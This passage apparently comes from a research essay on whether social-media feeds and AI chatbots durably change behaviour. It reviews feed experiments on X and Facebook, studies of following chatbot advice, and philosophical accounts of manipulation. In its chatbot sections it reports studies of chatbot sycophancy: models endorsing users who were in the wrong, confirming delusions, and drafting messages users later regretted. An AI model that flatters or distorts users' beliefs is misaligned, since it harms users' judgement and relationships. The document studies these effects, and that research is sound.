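Some of the results also fit the forced-exploration account poorly. If the recommender had been showing people too few celebrity videos, that category should have gained most, but in the eight weeks after the campaign its share of the feed rose by only 0.6% of its previous level, compared with 3.9% for games. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the system would learn most from the campaign about people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences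 between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

The gradual decline also needs explaining, because the benefit should have lasted if the system had discovered a stable taste and the feed now suited people better. The other group may have caught up, since the platform trains its software on data from all its users. In that case, the experiment underestimates the effect. Alternatively, part of what the system learned may have been a passing interest.

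The time of day might explain some of the spread between subjects more simply. People probably watch different things at two in the morning than at lunchtime, and the system scores each video partly by the time of day. If the campaign kept people up later for any reason, their feeds would include more of the subjects that are popular at night, even if the system's estimate of each person's tastes had not changed.

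It is still surprising that one short video could have such a large effect, and nobody has repeated the experiment on another platform. The campaign may have worked as intended on people who had not used the app at night in the week before. Among them, late-night use was about 2% lower in the eligible group, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Discovering a taste or creating one

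The effect could have outlasted the campaign for three reasons. The system may have learned more about what people already liked. People may have learned something about their own tastes, as Ruth may have done when she first saw an engine taken apart. Or their tastes may have changed.

A platform could separate the first from the other two by restoring its old estimates. After the campaign, it would reset the embeddings of a random half of the boosted users to their state in the week before the campaign. If late-night use in that half soon fell back to normal, the system's memory must have been sustaining the effect. If it stayed high, the users themselves had changed. The platform would have to look at the first few days, because a system that adapts within 200 videos would soon relearn any new behaviour.

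It is harder to separate people discovering their own tastes from people acquiring new ones. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models how people learn what they like from what they consume. In the model, they learn most when they try one thing at a time. If two things always come together, people may credit one with the pleasure of the other, and a company that controls the combinations can prolong the mistake. Ruth has nearly always watched motorbike films in bed at the end of a long day, so she may be mistaking the pleasure of lying down for a love of motorbikes.

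The word "discovery" can also make an outcome sound better than it is. In Luo and colleagues' model, a feed suits someone better if she watches more of it, even if it keeps her up until three in the morning. Some people may have been glad to find more videos they enjoyed. Others may have wanted to stop but couldn't, like the people in the phone experiment who used a tool to limit themselves. The campaign's records don't include how people slept or whether they were happy with the extra viewing.

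## Have social media feeds lastingly changed what people think and do?

The sleep reminders changed how much people used an app for weeks, but nobody asked those people what they thought or wanted. Most of the experiments on whether feeds change minds have been run by political scientists, who do ask such questions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these for judging whether such changes last.

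### The experiment on X

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the feeds and paid them a few dollars each to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. X played no part in the study. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

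Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the other 3,759 switched it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). With an effect of that size, about 55% of the people who switched would be more conservative than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Switching it off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported, how they felt about the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

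The averages for the four groups at the end of the study show the pattern.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Republican policy priorities (0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
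| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. We would expect this if a few weeks on the algorithmic feed were enough to change people's opinions and the change lasted.

The algorithm's selection of posts plausibly explains the direction of the effect on opinions. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, at 11.3% compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect on opinions, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

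If the 0.12 built up evenly over seven weeks and none of it faded, the feed added about 0.017 standard deviations a week. If 14% faded each week, as in the phone experiment, the feed added about 0.026 a week. The weekly push of 0.02 assumed for Ruth is therefore realistic for at least one feed and one kind of outcome.

### How a followed account could prolong the effect

Suppose the algorithm shows someone a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows his account. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will stop seeing posts from the other strangers the algorithm showed her, but she will still see the activist's posts because she now follows him.

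Gauthier and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. A browser extension recorded what some participants saw, or would have seen, on each feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. So if they had switched back then, they would have returned to a more conservative feed than the one they had left.

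A followed account, like the efficient refrigerators in the home energy experiment, keeps having an effect whether or not anything in the person's mind has changed. She might lose interest in politics and still get the activist's posts every morning until she takes the trouble to unfollow him.

Followed accounts probably explain only part of the effect on opinions, though. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, while the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by 7.4. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, but others must have changed their views because of posts they simply came across. The 3.7-point figure is also uncertain, because it comes from 556 people whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could check and amounts to about ten people.

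### Did the effect last?

Nature Asia reported that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", but Gauthier and colleagues inferred this rather than testing it directly. They surveyed people before the experiment and again at the end of the seven weeks, while those who had switched the algorithm on were still using it. They did not then switch it off for those people and survey them again later. They inferred persistence because switching the algorithm on changed opinions in one experiment, while switching it off in the other did not. This may mean that the people who switched it off had already changed and stayed that way.

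The inference depends on the two groups being alike, but the 24% who began on the chronological feed had chosen it themselves. They tended to be older, better educated and more likely to be white than the rest, and they used X more for serious news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to even out such differences, the asymmetry remained. But they concede that personality could still explain it, because people who take the trouble to turn an algorithm off may react more strongly when a researcher turns it back on.

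Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many of the 24% had probably used it before. If its effects were permanent, those people should already have been affected, and switching it on again should have changed little. One possible answer is that the algorithm had changed, since Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year earlier.

There is also a mathematical difficulty, because persistence alone does not produce an asymmetry. In the simple model of repeated nudges, with a weekly push of *n* and a share *r* surviving each week, compare a long-term user who switches off for *t* weeks with one who stays on, and a newcomer who switches on for *t* weeks with one who stays off. In both cases the difference is the same:

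*n*(1 − *r*ᵗ)/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is high, the long-term user's opinions return slowly to where they were, but the newcomer's approach their final level just as slowly. An asymmetry requires the effect to build up faster than it fades. Followed accounts could produce this, because people can follow an account with one tap but need a reason to go back and unfollow it.

Suppose the algorithm's full effect is 0.14 standard deviations, a newcomer closes a quarter of the remaining gap each week, and someone who switches the algorithm off loses 2% of the effect each week. After seven weeks, the newcomer has moved by 0.12 standard deviations, as in the experiment. The person who switched it off has moved back by less than 0.02, which the experiment was too small to detect.

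The published estimates are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.03 after the algorithm was switched off. If long-term users had acquired an effect of 0.14, they lost at most about a fifth of it in seven weeks. That means at least 97% of the effect would have remained from one week to the next, compared with 86% in the phone experiment and about 90% after the sleep reminders. At that rate, at least half of the effect would remain after five months. But this calculation is meaningless if the algorithm never affected those users.

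Researchers could settle the question by switching the algorithm on for a random group, switching it off again after seven weeks, and surveying everyone several months later. For half the group, they could also remove the accounts people had started to follow in the meantime. If opinions returned to normal only in that half, the newly followed accounts had been sustaining the change.

### Experiments that found no effect

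The best-known evidence that feeds do not change political attitudes comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Over three months, the switch did not significantly change their political knowledge, views on the issues or hostility towards the other party.

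This experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it resembles the half of the X study that also found no effect. Most participants had presumably used the algorithmic feeds for years. If those feeds had influenced which pages and groups they joined, the chronological feed would still have shown them posts from those pages and groups.

The result still limits how large a quickly fading effect could be. Suppose the algorithm had raised hostility towards the other party by 0.1 standard deviations, and 14% of the remaining effect faded each week once the algorithm was turned off. After six weeks hostility would have fallen by 0.06, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03. So a temporary effect of that size is unlikely, unless the extra political content in the chronological feed cancelled it out. An effect that fades by 1% a week could easily have gone unnoticed.

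An experiment can avoid the problem of followed accounts by taking people off a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues point to two such studies of Facebook. In the first, in 2018, leaving Facebook reduced a measure of political polarisation. In the second, during the 2020 election, it reduced reported support for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both results fit the idea that followed accounts matter, but leaving Facebook also frees up time and removes contact with friends, so neither study isolates the effect of a feed.

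Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made recommendations more one-sided instead of switching them off. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in total. Two of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video for some people, and three did for others.

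The one-sided suggestions changed which videos people chose. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower for those who received one-sided suggestions than for those who received balanced ones. But opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, each experiment could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The main exceptions, in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues chose the videos themselves and made some sequences increasingly extreme, but this also had little effect on opinions.

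Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a liberal one, and the gap was two or three times the smallest shift the experiments could reliably detect. The surveys could therefore measure a change of mind, and the mix of suggestions added little to the effect of the first video.

People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered the final survey immediately afterwards. The results are strong evidence against the idea that an evening of slanted recommendations turns ordinary viewers into radicals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of using a feed every day. If YouTube shifted opinions by 0.02 standard deviations a week, as X may have done, the effect of 23 minutes would have been far too small for them to detect.

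### Changing how hostile a feed is

One experiment did find that showing people less of something they had long seen in their feeds changed them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for posts expressing things like hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved such posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were unchanged.

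After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals for both estimates only just exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American party hostility. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

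Here the effects of more and less exposure were about equal, unlike in the study by Gauthier and colleagues. One likely reason is that the extension moved hostile posts down regardless of who wrote them, including posts from accounts the person had chosen to follow. Another is that warmth towards the other party may depend largely on what someone has read recently. If so, it would change quickly in either direction and would probably return to its old level within weeks of the extension being removed. Piccardi and colleagues could not check this because their last survey was the day after the experiment ended. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they were scrolling, and seeing more had the opposite effect, but these differences were no longer detectable in the final survey.

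In an experiment published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy changed which news outlets people followed on Facebook, without altering the algorithm. Levy randomly offered users the chance to follow several liberal or several conservative outlets. People offered outlets from the other side visited more of that side's news sites and became less hostile to the opposing party, but their political opinions did not detectably change. Even when people followed outlets from both sides, Facebook's algorithm showed them fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones.

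Levy's participants changed their feelings but kept their opinions, whereas the X users who switched the algorithm on did the opposite. Reading the other side's views also doesn't always reduce hostility. Piccardi and colleagues note that another experiment, from 2018, found that it increased polarisation. The accounts people follow can clearly influence them quickly. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,395 people in France and Germany, some of whom followed two news accounts for two weeks and became better informed. But the direction of the influence depends on the accounts, the platform and the question researchers ask.

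### From opinions to lives

The X experiment probably offers the best evidence that an ordinary commercial feed can change what people think, but the changes it found fall far short of a large life change. It measured views on Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities, which people can revise without changing what they do. Some of these views are beliefs about the world, so a person could change them and still want the same things. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), describes the results as shifts in specific attitudes and "not massive reconfigurations of belief systems".

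Outside politics, researchers have rarely followed people for long. *More of the Same?* (Kasangu, Starke and Trattner) tested whether a personalised news feed changed which topics 166 people liked. It found no significant change, but the second session came only 48 hours after the first.

*Boosting Blood Donations Through Facebook Engagement* (Ramondt, Kerkhof and Merz, 2025) reports a Dutch trial that used blood bank records to track donations by 1,891 newly registered donors for a year. The researchers asked a random group, once, to follow the blood bank's Facebook page, which posted about four times a week. After a year, the odds of having made a first donation were 32% higher in that group than in the control group, although the true difference could be as small as 1%. The group also made 17% more donations in total, but its attitudes to giving blood had not changed relative to the control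 group's.

A single request led to different behaviour a year later, with no measurable change in the feelings or intentions people reported. Questionnaires alone would not have detected the effect. However, these people had already volunteered to give blood, and the page was meant to encourage them. The trial did not test for effects on other parts of their lives.

A study of jobs, relationships or health would need similar records, such as tax data, marriage registers and prescriptions, and participants' consent to link those records to their randomly assigned feeds. It would also need to be very large. If 10% of people leave their jobs in a given year and a feed raises this to 10.5%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 58,000 people in each group, more than twenty times as many as in the X experiment. The researchers would also have to name a few outcomes in advance.

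They would also need to track the steps between the feed and the life change. If people with one feed lost their jobs more often, records of their sleep and working hours might show whether this was because they were tired or because they had come to want a different career. Following everyone for a year or two after the assigned feeds ended would show how much of the change lasted.

The hardest part of measuring lasting effects may be finding people whom feeds have not already influenced. Researchers could recruit people opening their first account, but many would be teenagers, and few ethics committees would let researchers assign teenagers for years to a feed suspected of harming them. A platform could instead introduce a new feature in randomly chosen towns first and compare those towns with the rest. It would have to keep the feature unchanged throughout the study, but platforms rarely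 go that long without changing their algorithms.

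## Do people change their lives on the advice of AI chatbots?

Ruth's feed affected her Portuguese only indirectly, by keeping her up late. Suppose that in January she asks a chatbot whether to enrol again, and says that she is tired, has fallen behind and has a new hobby. The chatbot praises her honesty, suggests a break, and drafts a polite message to her teacher that she can send with one tap. That one conversation could settle whether she enrols, while the feed took three months to affect the decision.

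This influence only has to last until the enrolment date, and it doesn't have to spread from one behaviour to another because the conversation is about the class itself. The chatbot may also remember what Ruth wrote in October, and she has asked it for guidance, which she never did with the feed. Such requests are common. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their personal lives.

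Chatbots can also influence people gradually, as feeds do. Someone who talks to one every day might come to depend on it, or find their friends less satisfying, without asking for either change. We can learn little about these small, unrequested influences from evidence that people follow advice they asked for, so the two kinds of influence need separate experiments.

### One conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the effect of a single conversation on 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies or interests instead. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two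 to three weeks later.

Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice. In the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% did. People did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used software to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice each person received was. More than 60% of those who received high-stakes advice reported following it, although only seven people received advice in the highest category.

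Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no difference in well-being between the groups. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

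The 75.6% figure depends on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Even if every answer was accurate, the figure would not measure how often the chatbot changed what someone did. A man who has been meaning to see a doctor about his back may ask a chatbot, read that he should go, and go. He has followed the advice, but he might have gone anyway. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members received different advice about different things.

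Researchers can test whether people follow AI advice by randomising the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions chose an investment portfolio and then received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI model. The typical person who revised their portfolio made about half of the recommended change, along with other changes the model had not suggested. Two leading models recommended substantially different portfolios when given identical information, so the amount of risk people take with their pensions could depend on which chatbot they use.

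*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants with a chance of winning £97 decided how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT first, some with another person, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither had a detectable effect on how much they gave. With about 140 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation. People may also have firmer views about charity than about portfolios.

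All three experiments tested one fairly large influence. But the researchers arranged the advice, and people who seek advice themselves may be more willing to act on it.

### Flattery

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

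Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Each person received replies that either endorsed or criticised their side of a conflict. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after endorsement than after criticism.

| What participants did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined a conflict and read a reply in a warm or a machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
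| Imagined a conflict and read a reply labelled as coming from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. People also trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

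The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of that difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so we don't know whether the people who were flattered were less likely to apologise in the end. Research on recycling and energy use has found that intentions can change when behaviour doesn't.

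Flattery may be less common in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's own estimate that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships, the subject on which Cheng and colleagues found that flattery did harm.

### Weeks of conversation

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and they studied repeated flattery rather than a single exposure. They recruited 1,364 Americans for a three-week experiment. Most had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

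Users of the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one, rating them 5.51 out of 7 rather than 5.70. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. This second shift appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick change than a gradual one. If this was a spillover, it affected how people felt about their social lives, with no detectable change in the time they spent with others.

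Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, so people who keep returning to a chatbot do not necessarily enjoy it. A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes more as he enjoys them less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots can separate wanting from liking in a similar way. They altered the internal activity of a language model to create five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

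At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among users of the warm versions. By the end, those users' intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points stronger. Among another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, its warmth made no detectable difference to their intentions a month later.

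This is fairly good evidence that many small, unrequested influences can change what people want, or at least what they say they want. It is less clear how long the change lasts, because the final measurement came at the end of the four weeks. Sadness increased mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so the increase may partly have been a reaction to losing it.

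Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people would fall into this group by chance, because each person gave only four weekly ratings of sadness. But chance should affect every version of the chatbot equally, and about one more person in every 23 fell into the group with the warm versions. The warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or social lives.

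Giving chatbots more information about their users had little effect in two experiments. Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations, which made no difference to most outcomes. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, access to personal details raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. However, a chatbot that someone has used for years may hold far more information than either experiment provided.

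Evidence that chatbots make people lonely is mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. But participants chose how much time to spend, so becoming lonelier could have led them to use it more. The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke and what kind of subject they discussed, which had only small effects, but they had no comparison group without a chatbot.

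*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a better comparison, in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took chatbots away from existing users, whereas both trials above gave people a chatbot to use. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. The difference in daily social contact grew over the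 two weeks. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. During the ban, some reported asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues instead. This is the kind of spillover Franklin and his co-authors had in mind, since people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe may see less of their family without intending to. The results should be treated with caution because participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group finished the study compared with 74% of the one-day group. All of them had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the most dependent users.

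People with AI partners may have changed their lives more. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, followed 16 young adults through diaries and interviews. The participants reported feeling better and learning social skills, but also losing interest in romance with people, and compared their relationship with the AI to a drug they could not quit. The study was small and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the AI reduced their interest in dating or appealed to people who were already losing it. Attachment of this kind may also transfer between products. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week the users saw it in much the same way as their own companion.

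### What happens in real conversations

Trials are a poor way to find the rare conversations that go badly wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "disempowered" if a conversation leaves them with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

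Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude itself to rate each conversation. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

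A few conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. About 0.048% contained evidence that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it, in some cases by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, people had acted against their own values. Many regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred. A ready-made message works rather like a default, because sending it takes less effort than writing one's own.

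In most of these cases, the influence was large and people had asked for it, often by requesting a verdict on a partner or the exact words to send. The true rates are probably higher, because Sharma and colleagues could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, and so could detect regret only if the person expressed it in the same conversation. They also could not compare Claude's advice with what a friend would have suggested.

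They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when people had acted against their values, presumably because many already regretted it. But it was still above average when people had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

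Companies train chatbots on people's preferences, so users' high ratings of bad advice could lead chatbots to give more of it. To test this, Sharma and colleagues generated many replies to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They then used a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people will prefer, to pick the replies people would probably like most. This did not greatly raise or lower the share of disempowering replies, so the model did not favour them as strongly as users' ratings did.

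## Why can a gradual change count as manipulation when no single step does?

Ruth gave up Portuguese without ever deciding to. She decided to watch another film, to stay at home one Tuesday and, in January, to put off enrolling. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called this way of arriving at a major change "drifting" in *Opting* (1984–85), and returned to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2006).

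Ullmann-Margalit was mainly interested in decisions like Edward VIII's to give up the throne for the woman he loved. Such a decision changes what a person believes and values and cannot be undone, and the person knows this when making it. The person also goes on judging the chosen life against the rejected one. People who drift make decisions that matter just as much, and they know that they are deciding, but they never think they are deciding anything big. They see only in retrospect that a series of small steps settled the course of their lives. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who reported that people sometimes enter careers and marriages this way, and that law-breakers often drift into a life of crime without ever choosing it.

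Small steps can also be a sensible way to make a big decision. Someone who is unsure about marrying can live with their partner first, and an academic with an offer from abroad can teach there for a term. They know what they are trying out, and they can turn back. Ruth could also have turned back on any evening, but she did not know that a larger change was under way.

By the summer, she might come across her old textbook and realise how much she has changed since October. That alone would give her no reason to feel manipulated, since people often drift without anyone steering them. Or she might learn that the app kept putting long films at the top of her feed at eleven because its records showed that they kept her awake. She would then have to reconsider decisions that she had regarded as her own. Either discovery is likely to come late, because nothing on any one evening prompts her to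 ask what is going on.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, explain why learning about the app's methods might make Ruth feel manipulated. They define manipulation as imposing an intentionally hidden influence on someone's decision-making. Persuasion openly gives people reasons or incentives, and coercion openly leaves them only one acceptable option, so in both cases people know what is happening and can take it into account.

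They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends parade the finest martinis in front of her until she has one. They have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing. Other friends know that she worries about her weight, so on the day of a party they share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles, suspects nothing, and decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated her, even though she would agree that she made the better choice. If she found out, she would realise that she had acted on their plan without knowing it.

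On any one evening, Ruth's feed is more like the martinis. The film is at the top of the screen, and she knows that apps recommend things they expect people to watch. The pattern over several months is harder to see, because she cannot tell from one evening's list that the app shows her longer films as the night goes on, or that it has stopped showing her the language videos she used to watch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises a similar worry about nudges that only provide information, since choosing which facts to present might be manipulative even if every fact is true.

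Hardly anyone knows every influence on their choices, so Susser and colleagues have to explain how much ignorance makes an influence hidden. They argue that people normally rely on sound assumptions about what influences them, and that a hidden influence makes those assumptions false. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette packet assumes that health officials put it there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Ruth probably assumes that films appear at the top of her feed because she might enjoy them. If the app puts them there because they keep tired people awake, her assumption was already false on the first night, although nobody could have discovered this from that night alone.

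A change can also build up step by step over a single working day. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber, the taxi app, showed drivers messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" when they tried to log off, and offered them the next passenger before the current ride had ended. A driver who meant to stop at six might still be working at nine, having chosen to accept every ride. Susser and colleagues think Uber clearly manipulated drivers with maps that mixed current and predicted demand and so misled them about their chances of earning more. They are less sure about offering the next ride early. It may feel manipulative, but the driver can see the offer and turn it down. The same could be true of an app that starts the next film automatically.

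### Too little reflection

Sunstein has long defined manipulation by how little an influence engages people's ability to reflect. In *Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, Sunstein (2025) calls it influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice". Covert influence often fails in this way, but by this definition open influence can be manipulative too. Franklin and his co-authors use much the same standard in the OECD article, so it is fair to judge their claim by it.

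Sunstein earlier defined an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage reflection. Susser and colleagues object that what counts as sufficient depends on values. Although this is a weakness in the definition, it helps explain how small steps can add up, because how much thought a choice deserves depends on what is at stake. A few seconds of thought is enough for choosing a film, but not for deciding whether to give up a language after two terms of evening classes. Ruth may have given each film enough thought, but she never gave enough to the change as a whole.

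Sunstein also applies the idea of accumulation to "sludge". In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he uses the word for needless barriers, not for self-serving nudges as Franklin and his co-authors do, and calls sludge "manipulation by a thousand cuts". A customer who wants to cancel a subscription may put up with one extra form, and then another, until she gives up. She notices each form because it gets in the way of something she is already trying to do, whereas Ruth's feed put nothing in her way.

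*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), another chapter of the book, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong: it fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their lives. The point about knowledge applies well to Ruth. The app recorded to the second how long she watched each film, but it had no data on the Tuesday class or the in-laws she wanted to talk to, so it influenced a choice about Portuguese without any information that the choice existed.

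### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be entirely open. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels guilty and cancels the trip. She knows exactly what he is doing, but it still seems natural to say he manipulated her.

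Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. A shop assistant who recommends a warm coat because the winter will be cold is revealing a reason to buy it. An assistant who gives the same forecast, but would have said anything to sell the coat, is acting manipulatively even if the forecast is right.

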